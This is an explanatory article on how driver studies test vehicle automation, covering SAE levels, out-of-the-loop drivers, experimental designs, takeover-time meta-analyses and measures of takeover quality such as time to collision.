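# How driver studies are used to test vehicle automation, and what they can show about safety

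## What a driver study of automation is

A driver study of automation is an experiment in which people sit at the controls of a real or simulated car that partly or fully drives itself. Researchers record what these people do, see and report when they have to act. The method belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and draws heavily on older research on pilots and plant operators. Carmakers run such studies while developing a system, and universities run them to find out why drivers respond late or badly.

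### What the car leaves to the driver

Engineers classify driving automation using a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (no human needed anywhere). Most automation on sale is Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment, with or without a warning. In Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may read or play a game, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a light.

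*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), guidance from a European project that included 13 carmakers, distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by when the car may ask the driver to take over. A Level 3 car may do so at any time, given enough notice, while a Level 4 car may do so only when it reaches the end of its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers built it for. The guidance recommends that even a Level 3 car have a fallback, such as stopping by itself, in case the driver does not respond. A driverless taxi has nobody on board ready to take over, so it has to rely entirely on its fallback.

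The levels describe duties, so a very capable car can have a low level. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of Tesla's FSD Supervised, whose driving behaviour comes largely from machine learning but which still requires an attentive driver ready to intervene. The driver has the same job as in a car that only keeps its lane and its distance, however well the system drives.

### Why watching is hard

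Long before drivers had to supervise automated cars, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people are poorly placed to monitor automation and take over when it fails. Her cases came from process plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operators with these two jobs, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

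People fail at monitoring automation because they can't sustain their attention. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for even a highly motivated person watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. People fail at taking over because their skills fade without use, and because they don't know the present state of a process they haven't been controlling. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly has no such preparation, and the task needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most investment in training their operators.

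Not all of this applies to driving. A road offers more to look at than a steady dial, and most drivers still do plenty of ordinary driving, so their skills have less chance to decay. But driving is the harder case in one respect, because partial automation relies on the driver to handle failures that unfold within seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures. She thought engineers should not build the process at all if they could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

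Later researchers called the resulting condition being "out of the loop". The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 American patent on aircraft control, but people used it so loosely that an international working group of academics, carmakers and officials set out to fix its meaning. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, gave the result:

- **In the loop:** the driver physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
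- **On the loop:** the driver does not control the car but monitors the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not he or she controls the car.

A driver who daydreams in an ordinary car is out of the loop because he or she isn't monitoring the road, which requires both watching it and understanding how the situation will develop. Partial automation needs the driver to stay on the loop, while conditional automation is designed to let the driver stop monitoring until the system signals him or her to take over.

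It was less clear how much harm this does than the popularity of the phrase suggested. Merat and colleagues wrote that researchers commonly assumed, without concrete evidence, that automation would impair drivers' responses, and they asked for more work in real conditions. The simulator findings did suggest impairment. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) recounts a 2009 experiment in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than manual drivers, even with an audible request, perhaps because they waited for the sound. It also cites a 2014 study in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) links inattention to crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and of an Uber test car and another Tesla in 2018. Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a set of test-track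 experiments with 106 drivers, refers in its subtitle to wrong predictions despite "eyes on threat and hands on wheel".

### One study from start to finish

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, studied whether a person's memory, attention and coordination predict success in taking over from a Level 3 car. They recruited 118 licensed, regular drivers aged 20 to 60. Many studies use narrower samples. For example, Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, drew all the participants for two test-track experiments from Volvo Cars staff, excluding anyone who worked on automated driving.

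Participants gave written consent but did not know the hypotheses. Some researchers also invent a cover story, because drivers who know what the experimenter expects may change their behavior to match. In *The Novelty Appraisal of the Feeling of Risk in Vehicles*, the experimenters hid from the 18 participants that they meant to evoke certain emotions, then revealed this at the end and explained why they had hidden it.

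Next came instruction and practice. The French team explained what a Level 3 car does and how to take over from it, and said there would be one training drive and one experimental drive. In training, participants drove manually for eight minutes and twice switched the automation on and off with nothing at stake. Practice also teaches people what to expect. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* kept hazards out of its practice drives, whereas Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, let every driver rehearse one failure of the automation before the test began.

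In the experimental drive, participants drove for a minute, switched on the automation, and a minute later began reading a text on a side screen. They read for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. That is much shorter than Bainbridge's half hour. Short automated drives are common in this research because laboratory time is expensive.

Then the car ahead moved left and revealed a stationary vehicle. The takeover request sounded with eight seconds left before impact, an interval researchers call the time budget. Two faster cars were coming up from behind in the left lane, and three seconds later the nearer one would enter the blind spot. A driver could move into the left lane between them, slow down and pull out behind both, or brake to a stop.

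The main measurement was coarse, scoring one if the driver hit nothing and zero otherwise. Other studies record takeover time, the delay until the first steering, braking or button input, or the minimum time to collision, which shows how close the event came to a crash. The name of a measure can be misleading. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Either action counted as a successful takeover if it happened within the event window. "Success" therefore meant that the driver reacted in time, but the experiment did not test whether the manoeuvre would have worked.

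After the drive, Schnebelen and colleagues showed participants a partial picture of the scene and asked them to add the vehicles they had seen and indicate how fast each was going. Many studies use rating scales at this point to measure trust, perceived safety or workload.

In the analysis, the best of several statistical models classified 70.79% of outcomes correctly. That is modestly better than predicting a crash every time, which would have been right for 59% of drivers in the earlier study that supplied the scenario. Better spatial working memory, better hand-eye coordination and higher annual mileage were linked to better outcomes.

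A smaller decision, to drop five participants, matters more for safety. The team excluded them for technical faults or for improper takeovers, which included losing control and not responding to the takeover request at all. This is defensible in a study of what separates skilled from less skilled responses, but an estimate of how often takeovers go wrong would have to include the participants dropped for improper takeovers.

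### Between-subjects and within-subjects designs

A study that compares two versions of a car can give each version to a different group of people (a between-subjects design) or have everyone try both (a within-subjects design).

When each driver tests only one version of a system, nothing they learn from one version can affect how they respond to another, but the study needs more participants. Wang and colleagues compared four windscreen displays by day and by night. Each driver saw one display in one kind of light, so the 48 participants were divided into eight groups of six. Every driver met both visible and hidden hazards, so that comparison was within-subjects. Wang and colleagues calculated that the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. They found no significant direct effect of the display on takeover success, but with such a low chance of detecting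 a medium-sized effect, this is weak evidence that the displays make no difference.

Testing everyone on both versions keeps differences between people out of the comparison. Suppose scores under each version have variance σ². If *N* people are split evenly into two groups, the estimated difference between the versions has variance 4σ²/*N*. If all *N* people try both versions, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. At ρ = 0.5, the second variance is a quarter of the first, so testing 24 people on both versions gives the same precision as splitting 96 people into two groups.

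The saving is real only if the first drive does not affect how the driver behaves in the second, and with surprising events it usually does. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers try two ways of sharing the steering. In one, driver and automation turned the wheel together; in the other, the automation gave up control when the driver applied enough force to the wheel. Each driver made four trips of under two minutes with each design, and on every trip the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers shuffled the order of the trips for each person and varied the motorcyclist's position so that practice would not favour either design, but this could not remove the effect of practice. Drivers were told at the start that the system might cause collisions and that they must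 intervene, and by the last trip they had already met seven of these failures.

Presenting events in a fixed order weakens even the comparison between them. In *Steering through Time* (2026), every participant met an unexpected pedestrian first and a crash scene second, so practice could equally explain a difference in results between the two events.

George and colleagues analysed their data with a mixed-effects model, the usual tool when each person supplies several measurements. In its simplest form it reads

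*y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the measurement for person *i* on trip *j*, *x*ᵢⱼ marks which design the car used, *u*ᵢ is that person's own tendency to be quick or slow, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. The answer to the experiment is β₁, the average difference between the designs.

### Simulator, test track, Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, field

Pipkorn describes the choice of setting as a compromise between control and realism. In a simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency for every participant without anyone being hurt in a crash. Simulators range from a steering wheel and a virtual-reality headset, which George and colleagues used with the speed fixed and the pedals disabled, to the moving cabin with a 210-degree view that Wang and colleagues used. No simulator exposes participants to real danger, and researchers need separate evidence to show whether its results hold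 on the road.

On a test track, drivers use a real car, with real motion and sight lines. Researchers limit how dangerous the event can be for ethical reasons, so the obstacle may be a garbage bag or an inflatable car. An experimenter often rides along, and most drivers remain at least somewhat aware of the experimenter's presence.

Another difficulty with using real cars is that the automation under study may not exist yet, or may not be reliable enough to carry people. In a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a person secretly drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. Pipkorn used a Volvo that a test driver controlled with a second steering wheel and pedals hidden at the middle of the back seat, while the participant sat in front. Such a vehicle can run on a track or on public roads. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) notes that researchers who want to see how people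 feel and behave in everyday traffic often welcome the unpredictability of the road. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), which concerns other motorists who encounter automated cars, objects that such tricks never expose participants to the behaviour of a real automated vehicle. The objection applies equally to participants inside the car, since a human is doing the driving.

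Field studies use working automation on public roads. Some follow a set route. In *Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020), a study of a Level 3 system, 21 people each drove the same stretch of German motorway twice. Others, called naturalistic studies, record people's everyday driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cars with partial automation, far more than laboratory studies collect.

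Collecting data on that scale gives the researcher less control. Nobody can stage an emergency in ordinary traffic, and many takeovers are just a driver turning onto another road or stopping at a light. After removing these and unclear cases, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers. Often there is no takeover request, so there is no obvious point from which to measure the driver's response time. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. The recordings came from cars fitted with equipment based on openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. Many came from volunteers in its user community, who are unlikely to be typical motorists.

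### Three questions a study may be asked

The most modest goal of a driver study is to find out which of two designs is better. In *TriDrive* (2026), 14 people used their own cars to compare two driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether a driver is attentive. The order of the systems alternated, and participants did not know which was which. A fair comparison is enough to show which design is better, even if the people or the roads are somewhat unusual.

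A carmaker may instead ask whether enough drivers avoid harm when a given failure occurs. The share who do is the design's controllability, which Cao and colleagues include among the topics to check during development. One established pass rule for controllability uses 20 drivers. Because the share is compared with a threshold, its value matters, and so does who the drivers were.

The public mostly wants to know whether the vehicle is safe. That question covers every driver who will use it and every failure it will have, including failures that researchers didn't think to stage. Showing that the vehicle is safe takes more evidence than showing that it meets a threshold, which in turn takes more evidence than a comparison.

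## Takeover time: how fast drivers resume control

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first input. If the car makes no request, takeover time is measured from the critical event, such as the moment a stationary vehicle comes into view. If takeover time exceeds the time budget, the car collides or reaches another limit of its automation before the driver makes any input.

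### Where the clock stops

An international standard, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers interpret this starting point in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press on the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Smaller inputs may only steady the car.

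Studies commonly vary in other ways in how they measure takeover time. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), the measured time ended when drivers pressed a red button on the steering wheel. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) separates "reaction time", which ends at any movement of the wheel or press of the brake, from "takeover time", which ends at 2 degrees of steering. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses "takeover time" for the interval between the driver's intervention and the collision. Anyone comparing times from two studies therefore has to check that both cover the same interval.

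### An experiment with two time budgets

In *“Take over!”*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how long before a hazard an automated car must alert a driver who has stopped watching the road. Many later studies copied their experiment. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving-base simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. Participants did a visually demanding task on a screen to keep their eyes off the road, and half of them held the screen in their hands.

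After about 14 minutes on average, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right lane, just as the participant's car sounded a tone and showed an icon. The accident was 5 seconds away for half the participants and 7 seconds away for the rest. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. Each person met the accident only once. The researchers excluded four people who had already been paying attention to the road, which left 15 in the 5-second group and 13 in the 7-second group.

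| Average time after the request | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

The first two rows come from Gold and Bengler's *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* (2014), as Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) quote them in *What determines the take-over time?*

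Drivers given two extra seconds to take over looked up 0.2 seconds later and touched the wheel 0.3 seconds later, but they braked one second later and steered 1.4 seconds later. Most of the delay therefore arose after their hands had reached the wheel, presumably while they were deciding what to do. They still had more time left when they began to brake, about 3.9 seconds compared with 2.9 seconds in the other group.

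Gold and colleagues also had a group drive the same route manually, without a warning tone. With 5 seconds available, these drivers reacted after 1.23 seconds on average. This suggests that automation slows reactions considerably, but the average comes from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who had swerved before the accident was visible.

In a Daimler simulator, Zeeb and colleagues found a similar split between early and late stages. They analysed 89 drivers who wrote texts or searched the internet on a fixed display while the car drove itself. They used video of the last minute before an emergency to sort the drivers into three groups, based on how often each driver looked at the display and how long each went without looking at the road. The longest spell without a look at the road averaged 44 seconds in the group they labelled high-risk and under 9 seconds in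 the low-risk group.

These groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked up (0.69 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (1.14 seconds), but the high-risk group braked later, after an average of 2.31 seconds compared with 1.63 seconds in the low-risk group. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that takeover time depends more on thinking than on movement. However, their drivers only had to let go of a rotary knob, and the conclusion holds less well for people with something in their hands. The braking averages also leave out nine drivers who never braked.

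Drivers start using the controls well before they have a full picture of the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips grew longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who brakes after two or three seconds knows much less about the surrounding traffic, which is one reason researchers also measure takeover quality, meaning how safely the driver handles the car afterwards.

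### What 129 studies found

Dozens of similar experiments followed, and their results varied widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 129 of them. The studies had 4,556 participants in total and yielded 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were very fast when the task was trivial. In one study, they braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from a study in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

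Each of the 520 values is the average (in a few studies, an adjusted median) for a group of people in one condition. Later writers sometimes overlook this. Liang and colleagues, for example, call the values "takeover cases" in their review. Individual takeover times must have varied much more than the range of the averages suggests.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the averages in three ways. The within-study analysis compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device, and averaged the differences. Because the rest of the experiment stayed the same, these differences show cause and effect, but each averaged difference is based on only 4 to 17 studies.

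The between-study analysis looked for correlations between all 520 average takeover times and features of the experiments. It draws on far more data, but experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. For example, when researchers compared conditions within a study, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. Across studies, drivers were slower with a request, averaging 2.75 seconds compared with 2.40 without one. This is probably because researchers mostly omit the request when they study partial automation, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road.

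The third method was a mixed-effects model, the tool that George and colleagues used, but with studies in place of individual drivers. It estimates all the effects together, and in simplified form it reads

ln *T* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *u* + ε

where *T* is the average takeover time, each *x* is 1 if the experiment had a certain feature and 0 if it did not, and *u* now belongs to the study. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of *T*, each feature multiplies takeover time by a fixed factor. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so holding a device makes takeovers 26% longer. Zhang and colleagues took as their baseline a Level 3 car with an audible request, a visual task that left the hands free, high urgency and no other traffic to consider. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for this case, and 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device.

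| Change in conditions | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not estimated |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |

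The direction of each effect is more certain than its size. Vibration and sound each had a 1.41-second advantage over a visual-only request, but both figures come from five or fewer studies, and the benefit of sound is about half a second in the model. Zhang and colleagues judged that the type of request mattered relatively little as long as drivers could hear or feel it. They advised carmakers to focus on preparing drivers to take over, and to forbid handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover was possible.

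Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. Gold and Bengler found that takeovers improved the second time even when the scene looked different. Many published averages therefore come from people who had practised minutes earlier, and an owner whose car has driven without trouble for months will probably be slower.

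### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew in research on ordinary braking, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or shift into a better driving position before they take control. The results for age fit this explanation. The within-study comparisons showed no consistent effect of age on takeover time, although some compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, so a difference should have appeared if takeover time mainly measured reflexes.

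Part of the pattern could be an artefact. A driver with a three-second budget cannot record a five-second takeover time, because the car crashes first, and researchers have left drivers who never responded out of their averages. Short budgets would then produce short averages even if drivers behaved the same. But the drivers in Gold and colleagues' 5-second group did brake earlier because they had less time. They first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.34 seconds, so few if any can have been close to the limit, and the artefact cannot explain the result.

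Takeover time varies, even for the same person, with the situation and what the driver thinks it requires. A low average is a poor design goal, since drivers may be responding quickly only because the car has given them little time. Zhang and colleagues recommended giving drivers more time instead, through longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles.

### Takeovers without a hazard

Many takeovers will not be emergencies, such as when a car reaches its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied this neglected case. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and handed over or resumed control when the car prompted them. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions,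 and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the median extra time drivers took without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what they were doing.

A driver who took 25.7 seconds to resume control may not have needed that long. With no hazard ahead there was little reason to hurry, and the same person might have braked within three seconds for a crashed car. The figure reflects what happens when drivers choose their own pace, and Eriksson warned against applying time budgets from emergency studies to routine takeovers. A driver given seven seconds may manage it, but only by rushing, and may swerve or brake harshly. That is acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but on an ordinary approach to an exit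 it creates a danger for other road users that a longer budget would have avoided.

### Newer work on tasks and signals

Later meta-analyses have mostly refined these results. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024) pools 42 papers and sorts tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that combined looking and thinking lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more, which agrees with the earlier finding about handheld devices. This helps to clarify that Zeeb and colleagues' conclusion that thinking determines takeover time holds as long as the hands are nearly free, since movement adds a further delay when they are occupied.

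A non-driving task can even help drivers respond faster. Gold and Bengler describe an experiment in which people who made a phone call during automated driving braked sooner than people with nothing to do, perhaps because the call kept them alert. A driver who would otherwise be drowsy may be better off with a task than without one, provided that it leaves the eyes and hands free.

*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) combines 19 studies of vibration and other touch signals. Drivers generally responded faster to these than to visual signals, especially when a task was occupying their eyes, and combining touch with other signals helped further. Drivers often responded faster to signals through the hands than through the seat, though this depended on the circumstances. Drivers cannot feel a steering wheel vibrate when their hands are off it, such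 as when they are holding a phone.

The choice of signal matters much more for some drivers than these averages imply. An audible request doesn't help a driver who cannot hear. The designs in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* combine a visual display with nine vibrating elements in the driver's seat, which can switch on in different sequences to convey information or an instruction.

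### Comparing two requests fairly

A carmaker testing whether a new takeover request brings drivers back sooner than the old one can easily spoil the comparison. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out to study whether a scent could support an audible request, and they were unusually open about what went wrong.

Eighteen people took part, and each was to try three arrangements: a beep alone, a beep with peppermint scent released at the same moment, and a beep with the scent released three seconds earlier. Before the takeover request, the car drove itself for 20 minutes on a monotonous route while participants had nothing to do but watch. The team used the same recording of the beep at the same volume in all three arrangements and always measured takeover time from the beep.

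The study still had two flaws. Each arrangement had its own set of traffic scenarios, so an easier scenario could explain a faster response to one arrangement. The team also lost 21 of the 54 planned trials to technical interruptions, which upset the balance between the arrangements.

The scent was also hard to control. An experimenter released it by hand when the computer gave a cue, and people in a pilot test noticed it only about three seconds after the spray. In the main experiment, drivers recalled smelling it in 8 of 13 trials when the cue came with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when the cue came earlier. Because most drivers in the early-scent arrangement recalled only the beep, the experiment could show little about the effect of early scent, whether or not takeover times differed.

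The team therefore declined to rank the three arrangements. They called for a new experiment that pairs every arrangement with every scenario, releases the scent automatically and measures when it reaches the driver. Most requests use light, sound or vibration, which arrive almost at once, but it still matters when the driver notices them, since someone looking at a phone may miss a symbol on the dashboard.

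### Why averages mislead

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites 2.72 seconds as roughly the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. This is a misreading, because the figure is an average of averages and many drivers take longer. It is also dangerous, because those slower drivers are the most likely to crash.

An illustration shows how much the average can hide. Suppose that takeover times in some situation have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.0 second. Suppose also that they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This gives the times themselves a long tail on the slow side, as one would expect, since nobody can respond in less than no time but a few people respond very late. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithms are then

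σ² = ln(1 + 1.0²/2.7²) ≈ 0.129, so σ ≈ 0.359

μ = ln 2.7 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.929

The median driver takes e^0.929, or about 2.5 seconds. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of drivers respond, lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale:

e^(0.929 + 2.326 × 0.359) ≈ 5.8 seconds

A budget of 7 seconds is about 2.84 standard deviations above the mean on the same scale. Since 0.23% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, about 1 driver in 440 would fail to respond in time. If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than 1 driver in 100,000 would fail to do so.

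The result is just as sensitive to the spread. If the mean stays at 2.7 seconds but the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, about 1 driver in 55 exceeds the budget. The first input also only begins an evasive manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre takes two seconds, the driver must start it within five seconds, and about 1 in 35 would start too late even with the smaller standard deviation.

If 1 driver in 440 exceeds the budget, a typical experiment with 28 drivers has about a 6% chance of including at least one such driver. The distribution used here is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the averages of their studies better than a bell curve did, but that does not establish the shape for individual drivers, and a smooth curve fitted to alert volunteers does not account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Groups with slower averages also varied more, with a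 correlation of 0.82 between mean and standard deviation, so an average does carry some information about the slow drivers. But Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to set a safe time budget, and they asked researchers to publish every takeover time instead of just the mean and standard deviation.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

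A budget long enough for nearly everyone would require the car's sensors to recognise problems from hundreds of metres away, since at 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in seven seconds and 333 metres in ten. Drivers may also take very early requests for false alarms, as Liang and colleagues note in their review. The review proposes that the car instead set a separate budget for each takeover, by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for completing the manoeuvre.

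*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined how long the buffer should be. In a simulator, 57 people each completed nine takeovers, which combined three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task. The time budget was always 7 seconds, and after each takeover participants indicated how much more or less time they would have liked. Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. Drivers' preferred buffer also stayed fairly stable as the traffic and the memory task changed, which would make it easier to build into a car.

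But the time budget never varied, so drivers had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds only if they took over within 1 to 2 seconds. These drivers may have done well because they had more time left, or because people who respond quickly also tend to drive well in an emergency. An experiment that varied the budget could separate these explanations.

Takeover time is also hard to predict because drivers take longer when they have a larger time budget. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, each extra second of budget delayed braking by about half a second. Drivers with a 7-second budget braked after 3.1 seconds, so adding a buffer of 5.5 seconds to that time gives a new budget of 8.6 seconds. If the same rate held for longer budgets, drivers would then brake after 3.9 seconds and have only 4.7 seconds left. Preserving the full buffer would take a budget of about 10.3 seconds, close to the 10 seconds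 that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers, according to Liang and colleagues. Predicting how quickly drivers could respond if necessary would be more useful for safety, but experiments mostly record how quickly they chose to respond.

Any such scheme also requires the car to detect its limits well in advance. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued their requests on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator needed longer than that to look up.

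## Takeover quality: how well drivers handle the car afterwards

Researchers measure takeover quality separately from takeover time because drivers who respond quickly do not always handle the car well. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with the longer time budget reacted later. They also handled the car better, with lower accelerations, according to *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018).

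### How a fast takeover goes wrong

A fast takeover does no harm in itself if the driver has already looked up, but a driver can also save time by acting before looking. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, participants took over by pressing a key. When the takeover request came while they were still busy with another task, between 17.9% and 25.6% of them pressed the key before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither the automation nor the driver was monitoring the traffic. When participants had first received a request to monitor the road, under 2.6% did this, and takeovers were generally faster as well.

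Drivers may also react equally fast but then drive very differently, so a study that measures only reaction time can miss the effect of a shorter time budget. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes an experiment with time budgets of 3, 4 and 5 seconds. Reaction times did not differ, but total acceleration was significantly higher with 3 or 4 seconds than with 5.

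### Time to collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a stopped car is 90 m ahead. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, 90/30 = 3 seconds. To stop from speed *v* within a distance *d*, a driver needs a constant deceleration of

*a* = *v*²/(2*d*)

At 30 m/s, a driver 90 m from an obstacle who starts braking after 1 second has 60 m left and must decelerate at 900/120 = 7.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. After 2 seconds only 30 m remain, and stopping would take 900/60 = 15 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide. The driver can then avoid a collision only by steering around the obstacle.

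The distance left equals the speed multiplied by the time to collision, so the formula becomes *a* = *v*/(2 × time to collision). Halving the time left doubles the braking needed. A driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds needs 10 m/s², which is about the limit for a good car on a dry road.

Researchers usually report the minimum time to collision during the event, and treat a larger minimum as a sign of a safer takeover. They disagree on how small a value is dangerous. Naujoks and colleagues list proposed thresholds of 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 seconds, and warn that drivers often cross such thresholds in situations that are not critical.

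For example, suppose a driver making an ordinary stop at a traffic light brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and comes to rest 2 m behind the car in front. When the gap is 4 m, the car is still moving at about 2.8 m/s, so the time to collision is 4/2.8, or about 1.4 seconds. This counts as a near miss under the 1.5-second threshold because the calculation assumes that both cars keep their current speed, even though the driver is already braking.

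### Many measures and no standard

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and counted which measures each one used. These are some of the main ones:

| Measure | What it captures | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lane position | How much the car wanders from side to side | 19 |
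| Minimum time to collision | How near the car came to the obstacle | 17 |
| Maximum acceleration or braking | How abruptly the driver changed speed | 7 |
| Number of collisions | How many takeovers failed outright | 7 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | How sharply the driver swerved | 5 |
| Time to first side-mirror glance | How soon the driver checked the next lane | 3 |

Each measure of takeover quality is useful for some events and misleading for others. Lane position is informative when the driver should stay in the lane, but a driver who correctly swerves around a crashed car will score badly. High acceleration matters because a car becomes unstable near the limit of its tyres' grip. Collisions are the clearest sign of failure but are too rare for small experiments. If 2% of drivers would crash, an experiment with 30 drivers has a 55% chance of recording no crash.

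Even measures with the same name may be calculated differently. Most of the papers that used time to collision took its lowest value during the event, but three took it at a fixed point, such as the driver's first input. If a driver starts braking when the time to collision is 2 seconds, and it then falls to a low of 1 second, the first method gives 1 second and the second gives 2. Cao and colleagues also counted ten different endpoints for takeover time. They proposed common names and definitions and called for further work on a formal standard.

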